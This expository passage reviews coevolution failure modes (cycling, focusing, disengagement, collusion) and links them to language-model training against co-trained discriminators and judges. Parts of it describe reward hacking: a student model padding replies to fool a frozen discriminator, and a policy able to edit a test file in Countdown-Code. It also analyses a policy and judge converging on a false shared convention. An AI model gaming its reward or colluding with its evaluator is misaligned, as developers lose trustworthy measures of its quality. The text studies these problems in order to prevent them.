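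### Winners that are worse than the players they beat

In another version of the game, each player has several numbers, and the number on which two players are closest decides the contest. Funes and Pujals state this rule for players with two numbers in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*. Under this rule, three players can beat one another in a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors.

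| New player | Player it beats | Deciding number | Sum of the new player's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,4) | starting player | none | 6 |
| (4,5) | (2,4) | second, 5 against 4 | 9 |
| (1,6) | (4,5) | second, 6 against 5 | 7 |
| (2,4) | (1,6) | first, 2 against 1 | 6 |

Researchers call a relation intransitive when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. In a game like this, each new player can beat the one before it, yet after three wins the first player is back.

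The loop follows from the rule that the closer number decides the winner. Whenever each player leads on one number, the winner leads by the smaller margin and trails by the larger one, so its sum is lower than the loser's and the win is a step backwards.

Intransitivity alone doesn't stop progress, however. Funes and Pujals analysed the simplest possible algorithm, which keeps one player, mutates it, and replaces it whenever the mutant wins. If mutations are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, half of the winning ones raise both numbers and half raise one while lowering the other by more. The first half add more to the sum than the second half subtract, so the sum rises by about 0.25 per accepted mutation on average. They proved that this algorithm wanders without direction only if the winning directions cancel out exactly, which almost never happens in a game chosen at random. They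 also describe a "deceiving" game in which the algorithm moves steadily toward players that lose to their own ancestors.

Their result for this rule assumes that the numbers can grow forever. When the numbers have upper limits, one player may be able to beat all the others, but the algorithm approaches that player without settling there. Close to the limits, few mutations can still raise both numbers, so most of the remaining victories are the harmful kind. Noble reports a worse outcome for whole populations of players with ten numbers each. The rule lowered their true quality, and Noble notes that this was not random drift.

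### Robots that rediscover old strategies

Some real tasks contain loops even though no rule guarantees them. In *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano evolved simulated robots to chase and escape. The predators had a camera, while the prey could move twice as fast but sensed only nearby objects. They evolved each population of 100 robots for 100 generations and repeated the experiment ten times.

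In Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, predator and prey robots kept returning to the same four strategies. Chasing predators caught prey that hid by a wall, so the prey started to run. Running prey outpaced the chasers, so the predators began to wait for them to come close. Waiting predators never reached prey that stayed still, so the prey went back to hiding, and chasing worked again. In the best run, the prey discovered running at generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98. When they tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all generations, average performance did not rise.

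At one point the prey evolved a strategy that could work against both chasers and waiters. They moved in circles while waiting and fled as soon as they sensed a predator. This general strategy didn't last, because prey were selected for how well they did against their current opponents, and the narrower pure strategy suited to those opponents did slightly better.

This happened even though each robot's score came from contests with the best opponents of the previous ten generations. A strategy can go unused for longer than that, so scoring against only recent opponents doesn't prevent its return.

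### Focusing and forgetting

Populations can also fail without cycling. In focusing, which many researchers call overspecialisation, a population improves only the traits that currently decide contests. Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players evolving against slow opponents. Hitting harder wins every match, so the players keep gaining power but not accuracy or stamina.

Watson and Pollack produced focusing with a game in which each player has ten numbers. Two players are compared on the number where they differ most, and the one with the higher value wins. A player with 10 on one number and 0 on the other nine therefore beats a player with 4 on all ten, even though the winner's total is 10 and the loser's is 40. According to Noble, the populations specialised on a few numbers at a time and no true generalist evolved.

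Forgetting is the loss of an ability that opponents have stopped testing. Mutations that damage the ability no longer lower fitness, so they accumulate. The population may need the ability again when opponents change, which is one way cycles start.

Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, found experimentally that focusing in games without loops can cause more trouble than intransitivity. They also proved that a large class of coevolution problems amounts to comparing players on several numbers at once, so the numbers game is less artificial than it looks. For language models, this makes focusing at least as serious a concern as cycling. For example, if a critic attacks only factual errors, the policy's tone can deteriorate without penalty.

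### Remembering old opponents

The obvious way to prevent forgetting is to keep testing against past opponents. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a hall of fame, which stores the best individual of every generation and draws opponents from the whole collection. Nolfi and Floreano tried this on their robots, drawing ten opponents at random from all previous generations. Average performance against all stored opponents now rose throughout the run and ended near the maximum. The populations used the same strategies as before but refined them instead of switching between them.

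Giving the prey a camera produced a similar but less complete improvement without the archive. Prey that could see a predator coming could get better at escaping and had less need to switch strategies. Some cycling therefore comes from a learner's limited abilities as well as from the structure of the game.

As a hall of fame (an archive of past champions) grows, the test it provides changes less and less. By generation 100, ten random draws from the archive have only about a one in ten chance of including the newest champion. Cartlidge argues that coevolution then approaches ordinary evolution against a fixed score, and the problem of getting stuck returns. The equivalent in language model training is a reward that gradually stops changing.

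Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, report that in more complex versions of the robot experiment, robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors than robots evolved without one. But when the two groups competed, the robots evolved without a hall of fame did better. Evolving with a hall of fame had adapted the robots to the particular opponents that happened to arise in their own history.

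Miconi and Channon distinguish local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress against past opponents and global progress against all possible opponents. Selection acts only on local progress, though an archive of past opponents can produce historical progress. Neither local nor historical progress guarantees global progress, which is what developers want. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, they add that no analysis of a single run can establish global progress, because every opponent in it shares the same history. They recommend tests against individuals from separate runs.

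This argument applies to a policy that beats every earlier version of its critic. The policy may have learned to write well, or it may have learned the weaknesses those critics shared.

#### A comparison of four methods

In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) ran such tests on a newer predator and prey task. They compared four methods, running each ten times with 75 billion simulation steps per run. *Archive* is the hall of fame. *Maxsolve\** limits the archive to 25,000 opponents and removes those that others outperform. *Archive\** fills one shared archive from ten separate populations, which makes the opponents more varied.

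*Generalist* keeps 80 robots on each side and has no archive. It copies ten of the robots and trains the copies for 20 generations against ten selected opponents. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents, including those they didn't train on, and replaces one of the worst originals with a copy only if the copy performs better. This test works like a validation set in machine learning, since it rejects changes that help only against the training opponents.

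The researchers then pitted the best predator from each of the 40 runs against the best prey from each run. A predator can score up to 1, with earlier catches scoring higher, and the prey scores 1 minus the predator's score.

| Method | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

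All four methods made global progress over the long run, but only Generalist improved in every phase, and the others sometimes went backwards. Archive* clearly beat Archive, while the difference between Archive and Maxsolve* was not statistically significant, so variety among the opponents seems to have mattered more than pruning the weak ones. The comparison did not include plain coevolution, so it ranks the methods but does not show how much each one adds.

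Even the winning method left exploitable flaws. One of its predators was generally effective but spun harmlessly on the spot when faced with a prey that moved back and forth. This weakness did not show in the predator's average score, only in matches against the right opponent.

### When one side wins every contest

Loss of gradient, which Cartlidge calls disengagement, occurs when every member of one population beats every member of the other. All members of each population then have the same score, so selection becomes random.

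Cartlidge explains why a strong population tends to bring this about. Suppose most parasites already defeat every host. Only the few parasites that some hosts can beat still distinguish better hosts from worse ones. But these parasites also have the lowest scores, so they leave the fewest offspring and selection removes them.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, demonstrated this with a version of the numbers game. Each player is a string of 100 bits, all initially 0, and its number is the count of ones. Each bit has a 0.5% chance of mutating per generation. The researchers can make the game easier for one side by changing how often a mutated bit becomes a 1. Each population had 25 players, each player faced five opponents, and the game ran for 1,000 generations.

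With a probability of 0.5 on both sides, neither population pulled so far ahead that it won every contest, and both reached 100. Mutation alone would have taken them only to about 50, so the rest of the gain came from competition. With the parasites' probability raised to 0.75 and the hosts' lowered to 0.25, both populations reached about 50 by generation 150, at which point every parasite beat every host. After that, mutation alone moved the parasites up toward 75 and the hosts down toward 25.

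The mutation rate determines the speed of the decline. Each generation closes 0.5% of the gap between the population's average and its resting level, so the gap halves about every 138 generations. In that time, hosts at 50 would fall to about 37.5, losing half of what they had learned. Chance could not bring the two populations back into contact because they had settled so far apart.

Unlike cycling or focusing, loss of gradient is easy to spot in the training scores, which stick at 0 for one side and 1 for the other. An algorithm can therefore detect it and respond without an outside measure.

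#### Rewarding opponents for losing sometimes

Cartlidge and Seth Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, stops rewarding parasites for winning everything. If a parasite wins a share $x$ of its contests, its fitness becomes

$$f(x,v)=\frac{2x}{v}-\frac{x^2}{v^2},$$

which is highest at $x=v$. The virulence $v$ runs from 0.5 to 1.

| Share of contests won | Fitness at $v=1$ | Fitness at $v=0.75$ | Fitness at $v=0.5$ |
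|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

At $v=1$ the formula leaves the ranking of parasites unchanged. At $v=0.5$ a parasite scores highest by winning half the time, and an unbeatable one scores zero. Cartlidge found that this kept populations from disengaging in both simple and complex tasks and outperformed earlier remedies, including Rosin's "phantom parasite", which only slightly lowers the score of an unbeatable player.

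The right $v$ depends on how lopsided the game is, which researchers often don't know in advance and which may change during a run. A later method, autonomous virulence adaptation (AVA), adjusts $v$ automatically, lowering it when the population's average score is above a target of 0.56 and raising it when the average is below. Developers who pause a discriminator's updates when it becomes too accurate have the same goal.

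Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge proposed substitution of the fittest, a method with no parameters to set. When the gap between the two populations' average scores grows, the method replaces some of the best members of the leading population with its worst, and some of the worst members of the trailing population with its best. The intervention gets stronger as the gap widens, up to the point where the populations are almost completely disengaged. In one lopsided run, it replaced the six fittest parasites with the six weakest, which removed a parasite that had pulled far ahead.

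Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared Substitution and AVA on 50 combinations of mutation settings, with 50 trials of each. Substitution kept the populations in contact in all 50 trials for 38 combinations, while AVA did so for 12. However, each method found a perfect host in every trial for 18 combinations, and AVA's hosts came closer to the maximum when one side had a very large advantage. AVA kept contact less often partly because it often lost contact only after finding a perfect host. Its developers had also calibrated it for shorter runs and a narrower range of settings.

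Continued learning therefore requires that neither the policy nor the discriminator ever dominates, but a training run that meets this condition may still be making no progress.

#### Comparing candidates on the same opponent

Miconi and Channon removed the problem in another way. At first they had members of two populations fight each other and replaced each individual after a fixed number of defeats, but one population soon dominated. They then compared two members of the same population by how well each did against the same opponent, using a continuous score instead of a win or loss. Even when both lose, the one that loses less badly can still gain an advantage.

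GRPO, which also compares candidates on the same task, can lose its signal when a judge gives only pass or fail. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, a group of eight has no passes 66% of the time, and the policy then learns nothing from that prompt. At a 50% chance, all eight answers get the same verdict less than 1% of the time.

### Keeping an equilibrium after finding it

All these remedies concern the search for better players. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, studied what happens after the search succeeds. A strict Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which either side would do worse by changing alone. Suppose a share $\gamma$ of all host and parasite pairs is at this equilibrium, and mutation leaves a pair unchanged with probability $q$. Benford and Lehre call an algorithm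 stable if it is overwhelmingly likely to keep at least that share for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

For the standard mutation methods analysed, no algorithm is stable if $q$ is below $\gamma$, because mutation alters too many of the copies even if selection picks the equilibrium pair every time.

Selection imposes a tighter limit. In one algorithm that they studied, PDCoEA, each round draws two pairs. It keeps the first if that pair's host and parasite both do at least as well as their counterparts in the second, each judged against the opponent in the first pair. Otherwise it keeps the second. Let $a$ be the share of each population that plays the equilibrium strategy. With probability $a^2$ the first pair is the equilibrium pair, and the algorithm keeps it. With probability $2a(1-a)$ only one member of the first pair plays its equilibrium strategy, and in the worst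 case the algorithm then keeps an equilibrium host with probability $a$. If neither member does, the worst case is zero. The total is

$$a^2+2a^2(1-a)=3a^2-2a^3.$$

If 60% of each population plays the equilibrium strategy, the share rises to about 65% before mutation, but if 40% does, it falls to about 35%. So in the hardest games, the algorithm loses the equilibrium when fewer than half of each population have adopted it, even without mutation. The limit on mutation is loosest when $a$ is three quarters, but even then $q$ must exceed 0.79, so mutation can alter at most about one pair in five. Benford and Lehre confirmed the general pattern in three games with known equilibria, using populations of 10,000. The observed boundary between keeping and losing the equilibrium always fell between their theoretical limits, but varied by game.

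Finding a good solution therefore doesn't mean that continued training will preserve it. The theorem's guarantee also covers only strict equilibria. In the earlier example where a discriminator received only the tone of an answer, a policy at equilibrium could become less truthful without losing reward. That equilibrium was not strict, so the guarantee would not apply to it. A strict equilibrium also need not be a good one, since populations can settle into stable states that are far from the best.

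### From evolving numbers to language models

These experiments show that a learner can keep beating its current opponents without getting better. The loop in the numbers game depends only on how contests are decided, so replacing random mutation with a more capable learner would not remove it. Watson and Pollack built their games to contain particular flaws, so we can't infer from them how often a story-writing policy will cycle. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues) argues that real games such as Go and StarCraft II combine a scale of overall strength with many loops among players of similar strength. If writing has the same structure, training could make real progress for a while and then begin to cycle.

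Several differences favour language models. Human references give a discriminator the same anchor at every update, while parasites in a numbers game respond only to the current hosts. A critic with no anchor is closer to the numbers game. Language models can also vary their behaviour with the prompt, which may help them as better sensors helped the prey, although none of these experiments involved a system of comparable size.

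Loss of gradient also has different consequences in the two settings. When selection stopped working in the bit-string experiment, random mutation kept damaging the hosts. In GRPO, equal rewards produce no change in the policy. If a KL penalty were still acting, the policy would lose some of what it had learned, but only by moving back toward a starting model that already writes competently.

Forgetting may be harder to prevent, because a single policy has to store all its abilities in one set of parameters, while a population of robots can keep different strategies in different individuals. Testing the policy against old critics might help, but Miconi and Channon's argument would still apply to critics from the same run.

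The numbers game also shows how to look for cycling when true quality is hard to measure. In the loop above, the sum went from 6 to 9, then to 7, then back to 6. An evaluator who compared quality at the start with quality after the first victory would report a 50% gain, but would report no change if the second measurement came after the third victory. Only repeated outside measurements during training would reveal the cycle.

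## Collusion in coevolution experiments

Coevolution can also fail through collusion, in which the two sides stop putting real pressure on each other. In cycling and loss of gradient, they still compete, but the contest no longer improves them. Collusion can settle into a stable state called a collusive equilibrium. It doesn't require a plan or communication, because training keeps whatever earns a good score or avoids a correction, and an easy opponent can make both possible.

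### The meta-game of learning

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, explained collusion by treating training as a game in its own right, which they called the meta-game of learning. When two programs learn chess by playing each other, the moves in the meta-game are the changes that training makes to each program, and the payoffs are whatever the training rule rewards. The programs may play poor chess at an equilibrium of the meta-game, and Pollack and Blair call such an equilibrium a mediocre stable state.

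They describe the meta-game as a teacher asking questions and a student answering them. The teacher is supposed to expose the student's weaknesses, but the student is rewarded for satisfying the teacher and avoiding correction. Performance on the real task, which they call the environment, is a separate measure of what the student has learned. In language-model training, the student is the policy, the teacher is the discriminator, critic or judge, and the environment corresponds to an outside measure.

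It is hard to choose the teacher's reward. If the teacher is rewarded when the student succeeds, it does best by asking easy questions. If it is rewarded when the student fails, its best questions may be too hard for the student to learn from. Having two learners of similar ability teach each other seems to keep the questions at about the right level, but it also lets each learner avoid correction by limiting what the other can test. In chess, two programs could do this by always playing for a draw, repeating one style of game, or taking turns losing on purpose.

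### The backgammon experiment

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to play backgammon by having it play against itself. A later version, TD-Gammon, reached world master level. This was surprising, because self-play in other games had usually produced programs that played oddly and did badly against human experts. Pollack and Blair suspected that much of the success was due to backgammon itself. To test this, they replaced Tesauro's learning algorithm with one of the weakest available.

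Pollack and Blair's network had 3,980 adjustable weights, all starting at zero. It rated every position that a legal move could produce, and the program chose the move that led to the highest-rated position. In each generation, Pollack and Blair added random noise to the champion's weights to create a challenger. The champion and challenger then played two pairs of games, using the same dice rolls within each pair but swapping the order of play. If the challenger won at least three of the four games, the champion's weights moved only 5% of the way toward the challenger's, which limited the damage if the challenger had won by luck.

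As an outside measure, Pollack and Blair tested the champion against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. The champion's win rate rose from zero to about 33% in 20,000 generations and then began to falter. Meanwhile, challengers were succeeding more and more often, which could have looked like faster progress to someone who saw only the training results. Pollack and Blair argued that four games were too few to separate skill from luck, so frequent replacements let the champion drift.

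Pollack and Blair restarted with a stricter rule, requiring challengers to win five games out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000. The champion at generation 100,000 won 40% of its games against Pubeval. However, only one of ten further runs on this schedule produced a competitive player, whereas all ten did when the requirement rose only after challengers' success rate had passed 15%.

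They also compared coevolution with training against a fixed opponent. The network learned quickly from a weak opponent at first but had little to learn from it later, and it learned very slowly from a strong one until it began to win some games. A version that used the current champion as the opponent beat all the fixed opponents, because this kept the chance of winning near 50%. This is good evidence for updating the opponent, at least in a game where the rules decide who has won.

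In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) objected to Pollack and Blair's claim to have roughly matched his 1992 results. He tested his old networks against Pubeval and repeated their experiment.

| Player | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|
| Pollack and Blair, generation 100,000 | 40% |
| Pollack and Blair, best player | 45% |
| Tesauro's repeat of their method, best player | 41% |
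| Tesauro's 1992 network of the same size | 56% |
| Tesauro's larger 1992 network | 60% |

Tesauro estimates that the gap between 40–45% and 56% corresponds to 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. The learning algorithm therefore mattered a great deal. Pollack and Blair's narrower finding that even a very crude learner can make substantial progress at backgammon through self-play still holds.

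### Why backgammon may resist collusion

Backgammon has no draws, so players cannot settle into drawing every game. The dice also lead to many different positions, so it is hard to keep repeating one style of game. To take turns losing, a player would have to hand over an easy win early, but later rolls can undo an early advantage.

Pollack and Blair measured how often this could happen. They took positions from their best-known network's games against itself and played each one out with 200 different dice sequences. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between 15% and 85%, so almost every position gave the network something to learn from.

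Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, compared backgammon with another success, Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which evolved to compete for a cube. They could improve in many small ways, such as growing a slightly longer arm or moving slightly faster. A creature that could handle the cube only on the left side of the arena could gradually extend that skill toward the right, because no natural barrier separated the two sides. Collusion needs such a barrier to keep the contest inside a small region.

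This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing games that differ in many ways. Training the same network on backgammon with fixed dice, or with draws allowed, would have tested it more directly, but Pollack and Blair did not report doing so. Blair and Pollack caution that adding randomness to a game won't always be enough.

### How easy contests become stable

Collusion can start within a single learner. Suppose a chess program begins to steer every game into one opening. Changes that improve its play in that opening now raise its score, while changes that would help elsewhere do not. As the program gets better at the opening, it gains more by steering games there. In Blair and Pollack's analysis, a second learner can break this loop by becoming strong in the same opening, which removes the advantage of steering games into it. But if the second learner also steers games there, each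 program's habit leads the other to specialise further. Both avoid tests of their weaker skills, and the weaknesses show only when they play a human or an unfamiliar program.

For this reason, Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1997) proposed evolving programs against people playing over the internet. The programs played Tron, a game in which players try to trap each other behind the trails they leave, and self-play had quickly had problems. People adapt too, but training the programs cannot make the human players agree to an easy game.

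Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998), in *Co-evolutionary Learning*, applied the same reasoning to software tutors that learn from their students. A tutor rewarded for correct answers can stick to familiar material, one rewarded for wrong answers can ask questions far beyond its students, and one rewarded for students' attention and ratings can become an entertainer. The entertaining tutor gets good ratings and its students avoid difficult topics, so neither has a reason to complain. Sklar and colleagues predicted these failures but did not observe them in classrooms. They built an arithmetic practice prototype to explore the problem, and expected that a tutor would need a careful balance of several rewards. Their entertaining tutor closely resembles a reward model that learns only from users' approval.

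Members of one population can also collude with each other. Cartlidge describes a game in which one population generates coin tosses and another predicts them. Ideally, every predictor would guess heads and tails equally often and win half the time. But if the tosses are balanced, predictors also win half the time when half of them always guess heads and the rest always guess tails. Each predictor would then lose more often than it wins against a coin that favours the other side. The scores are the same in both cases, so researchers have to inspect individual strategies to tell them apart. Cartlidge found that reduced virulence, combined with methods that preserve diversity, helped to counteract this kind of collusion.

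Another remedy changes how tests are scored. According to *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025), Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack warned in 1998 that an arms race can end in an equilibrium where both sides stop innovating. Cartlidge describes their proposed "friendly competitor", which evolves tests against two populations of solvers. A test scores well if the friendly solvers pass it and the hostile ones fail. A trivial test scores poorly because the hostile solvers pass it too, and an impossible test scores poorly because the friendly ones fail. But tests and friendly solvers both still score well when the friendly solvers pass, so they could evolve a private convention unless something else determines what counts as passing, as the order of the list does in sorting.

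### Whether opposed rewards rule collusion out

Pollack and Blair partly endorse the view that learners have no reason to go easy on each other in zero-sum games, where one's gain is always the other's loss. They write that small groups of mediocre champions can block progress only in games that are not zero-sum, and they cite a proof that appropriate self-play reaches optimal play in zero-sum games. But they also list chess and tic-tac-toe, which are both zero-sum, as games where collusion can occur.

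These positions are compatible if the score of a match differs from the benefit of staying unchanged. One example is a match between two equally strong chess programs under the first rule from the backgammon experiment, which requires a challenger to win three of four games. In this example, each program plays White twice, games are independent, and honest games never end in a draw.

| How both programs play | Average score per game | Chance that the challenger succeeds |
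|---|---|---|
| Both try to win | 50% | 31% |
| Every game is a draw | 50% | 0% |
| Black always loses on purpose | 50% | 0% |

The match is zero-sum in all three rows, and neither program scores more by colluding. But training changes the champion in about 31 of every 100 updates when both programs try to win, and never changes it in the other two rows. Both programs can remain unchanged at the same time, so the payoff from remaining unchanged over many updates is not zero-sum.

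Opposed scores make such an arrangement fragile. Suppose a new challenger tries to win as Black while the champion still throws its games as Black. The challenger wins both games as White. If it has an even chance of winning each game as Black, it has a 75% chance of winning at least one of the two and so replacing the champion's strategy. The arrangement survives only if training can't easily produce a challenger that plays Black well. That becomes more likely the longer the arrangement lasts, because programs lose skills that go untested.

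Opposed rewards therefore rule out collusion only when training can find the strategies that would exploit it. Benford and Lehre write that coevolutionary algorithms, which suit games with too many strategies to search in full, lack many of the strong guarantees of methods that search every possible strategy. A language model also has far too many possible answers to search in full.

Cartlidge cites a human example of collusion from the First World War, when Allied and German soldiers on the Western Front avoided killing each other unnecessarily by firing artillery at the same time each day and sparing mealtimes. Their armies had opposed aims, but soldiers on both sides gained by staying alive. Officers ended the truces by rotating troops and ordering small raids. The equivalents in training would be new opponents and tests that force a real contest.

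Experiments also show that opposed rewards can leave the search narrow. In Gomes, Mariano and Christensen's *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014), a predator's score was the share of trials in which it caught the prey, and a prey's score was the share in which it escaped. In 23 of 30 runs, the predators typically converged on driving forward at full speed and chasing whatever prey they saw. Two other strategies, which both involved waiting for the prey to come close, worked about as well, but only one run explored them.

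When Gomes and colleagues instead selected predators for behaving in new ways, the predators tried far more strategies. The best predators under both selection methods averaged 0.88 against a common set of opponents, so narrowing had not noticeably reduced their quality. The experiment shows that populations can really compete without exploring most of the good strategies, but it doesn't show that predators and prey were making things easy for each other. Gomes and colleagues also warn that populations stuck repeating a few strategies can still appear to be competing.

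### A policy and a judge trained to agree

In some forms of self-judging, the policy and the judge have no opposing incentives. Suppose a policy writes each answer in style X or style Y, a judge accepts only one style, and readers want X. The policy and the judge each earn one point when the judge accepts an answer. The judge could be rewarded this way if developers treated the policy's usual answer as correct. The table lists the policy's payoff first.

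| | Judge accepts X | Judge accepts Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes X | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Policy writes Y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are stable, because either side would lose its point by switching alone, but readers want only the one at X. Swapping the labels X and Y leaves every payoff the same, so agreement is no evidence of which style is right. DynamicRubric's reward for separating answers has the same symmetry.

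The outcome of training depends on its starting point. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the policy writes in style X, and $q$ the chance that the judge accepts X. The policy's average reward is $q$ for writing X and $1-q$ for writing Y, so it shifts toward X only when $q$ is above one half. Similarly, the judge shifts toward accepting X only when $p$ is above one half. If both learn by the same rule at the same speed, training ends at X if $p+q>1$ at the start and at Y if $p+q<1$.

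For example, a policy that starts by writing X 60% of the time will end up always writing Y if its judge starts by accepting X only 30% of the time. Agreement rises steadily from 46% to 100%, so a training log would look just as good as if the two had converged on X.

#### How many true labels are enough

Now suppose people have marked X as correct in a share $s$ of the judge's training cases. In these cases the judge earns $w$ points for accepting X and nothing for accepting Y, whatever the policy wrote. In the rest it still earns one point for agreeing with the policy. Suppose also that nothing in the judge's input reveals which cases people have marked.

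If the policy always writes Y, the judge earns $sw$ on average by accepting X and $1-s$ by accepting Y. The false outcome stops being stable when

$$sw > 1-s, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s > \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

Accepting X then gives the judge a higher reward, even if the policy never writes X. The judge therefore switches to accepting X. The policy follows only if it still writes X occasionally, because otherwise it has no rewarded example to learn from.

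If a labelled case counts the same as any other ($w=1$), more than half the cases need labels. A small share is enough only if each label carries extra weight. With $w=9$, the judge's payoffs at the false outcome are as follows.

| Share of cases with labels | Payoff for accepting X | Payoff for accepting Y | False outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | Stable |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 | Stable |
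| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Tied |
| 11% | 0.99 | 0.89 | Removed |

With $w=19$, the threshold falls to 5%. Labelling a smaller share of cases than the threshold still helps. With $w=9$ and 5% of cases labelled, the judge starts shifting toward X once the policy writes it more than 26% of the time, instead of 50%.

Labeling errors raise the threshold. If a share $e$ of the labels wrongly mark Y as correct, the condition becomes $s > 1/(1+w(1-2e))$. With $w=9$ and one label in five wrong, the judge needs labels on about 16% of cases instead of 10%. If half the labels are wrong, no number of labels is enough.

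The assumption that the judge can't recognise labelled cases matters even more. Suppose all the labels come from old prompts that look different from the current ones. The judge could then accept X on the old prompts and Y on everything else, and earn full marks on both. The false outcome would remain stable however many old prompts the developers added. To prevent this, they would need to draw the labelled cases at random from the outputs the judge scores during training.

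## Experiments with discriminators trained alongside the policy

A discriminator trained on reference outputs avoids the simplest form of collusion, because its training does not reward it for agreeing with the policy. Its labels are also correct, since the developers know which outputs are references, but they record only where an output came from. Training the policy against the discriminator could therefore improve the policy's outputs or only make them harder to tell from the references. These two outcomes are easiest to distinguish on tasks where a program can check the answers. On other tasks, researchers have had to measure how closely outputs resemble the references or how highly a judge model rates them.

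### Freezing the discriminator

Chi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether updating helps. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a small "student" model to answer like a stronger teacher, in this case GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's written replies. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each reply a score $D$. For each prompt the student writes eight replies, and the discriminator learns to score the teacher's reply $y_t$ above each student reply $y_s$ by minimising

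$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t)-D(y_s)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry form, with the teacher's reply always treated as the preferred one. The student's reward is $D(y_s)$, and the two models are updated alternately on every batch. Both first make one warm-up pass through the data, in which the student learns to imitate the teacher's replies and the discriminator learns to tell them from the student's.

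For comparison, Chi and colleagues gave a student the same kind of warm-up, paused its training while a discriminator trained on its replies for two passes, and then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward with replies of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. With the co-trained discriminator, reply length showed no such growth over what Chi and colleagues describe as thousands of steps. A third of that run's roughly 2,400 steps were warm-up, so the adversarial part lasted about 1,600 steps, which is still about five times as long as the student took to hack the frozen discriminator.

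This is good evidence that updating the discriminator stopped one hack, but weaker evidence about hacking in general, because the main sign of stability was the length of replies. A student that had learned to sound authoritative while getting more facts wrong would have looked just as stable. Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and, among those whose replies had an acceptable length, reported the one GPT-4o scored highest. This can hide a decline late in training.

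Even the selected students wrote more than the teacher. On the main set of chat prompts, the largest student averaged 439 tokens per reply, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the student before training. Chi and colleagues attribute the extra length to the student keeping its original habits, but on these prompts training moved the student away from both its original length and the teacher's. A discriminator can easily detect replies that are a third longer, so the student and discriminator were probably not in equilibrium.

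GPT-4o rated that student slightly above its teacher, at 52.1 against 51.7, though judge models often favour longer answers. Human annotators preferred GAD's replies more than half the time in almost every comparison with the original model and with a model fine-tuned on the teacher's replies, but they did not compare GAD with the frozen version. Chi and colleagues also did not test a frozen discriminator with a simple length penalty. This matters because Wiliński and colleagues found that removing length from their classifier helped nearly as much as refitting it.

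### Training with the answer checker hidden

Bou and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by choosing three tasks whose answers can be checked, without using those checks in the reward. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), uses a separate language model as the discriminator, which they call the judge. The judge reads the prompt and the final answer and outputs one letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to A.

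In the first task, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, it edits a short program so that three or four given numbers combine to reach a target. It can cheat on this task by editing the test file. In the third, it reads a molecule written in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, and works out the molecular formula.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, ran a similar test with a method called RARO, in which one model acts as both policy and critic. The policy writes an answer. The critic works as a discriminator, comparing that answer with an expert's and either identifying the expert's or declaring a tie. Their checkable tasks were DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems, and a plain version of Countdown.

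The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for Countdown-Code, where it gives the average reward out of 100. A well-formed answer that fails still earns 20 points, so if all the failures were well formed, an average of 87.8 means about 85% of answers passed. Judge and policy sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Task | Discriminator as only task reward | Checker as reward | Fine-tuning on references |
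|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (RAL, 4B judge) | 94.9 | 93.8 | 0.5 |
| Countdown-Code (RAL, 32B judge) | 87.8 | 85.8 | 44.9 |
| Molecular formulas (RAL, 32B judge) | 81.6 | 67.9 | 94.5 |
| Countdown (RARO, 1.5B policy) | 54.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| DeepMath (RARO, 7B policy) | 57.5 | 66.2 | 42.3 |

These results are the best evidence that a co-trained discriminator can teach a policy to produce correct answers rather than answers that only look correct. On the first two tasks, RAL and the checker differed by less than the margin of error. RARO came close to the checker on Countdown but fell almost nine points short on DeepMath, where judging an answer can be as hard as producing one.

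On molecular formulas, RAL did much better than training with the checker. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because the checker gives every wrong answer the same reward. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO has nothing to learn from, while a discriminator can still score some wrong answers above others. However, plain fine-tuning did better than either, so the result doesn't show that this task needed a discriminator.

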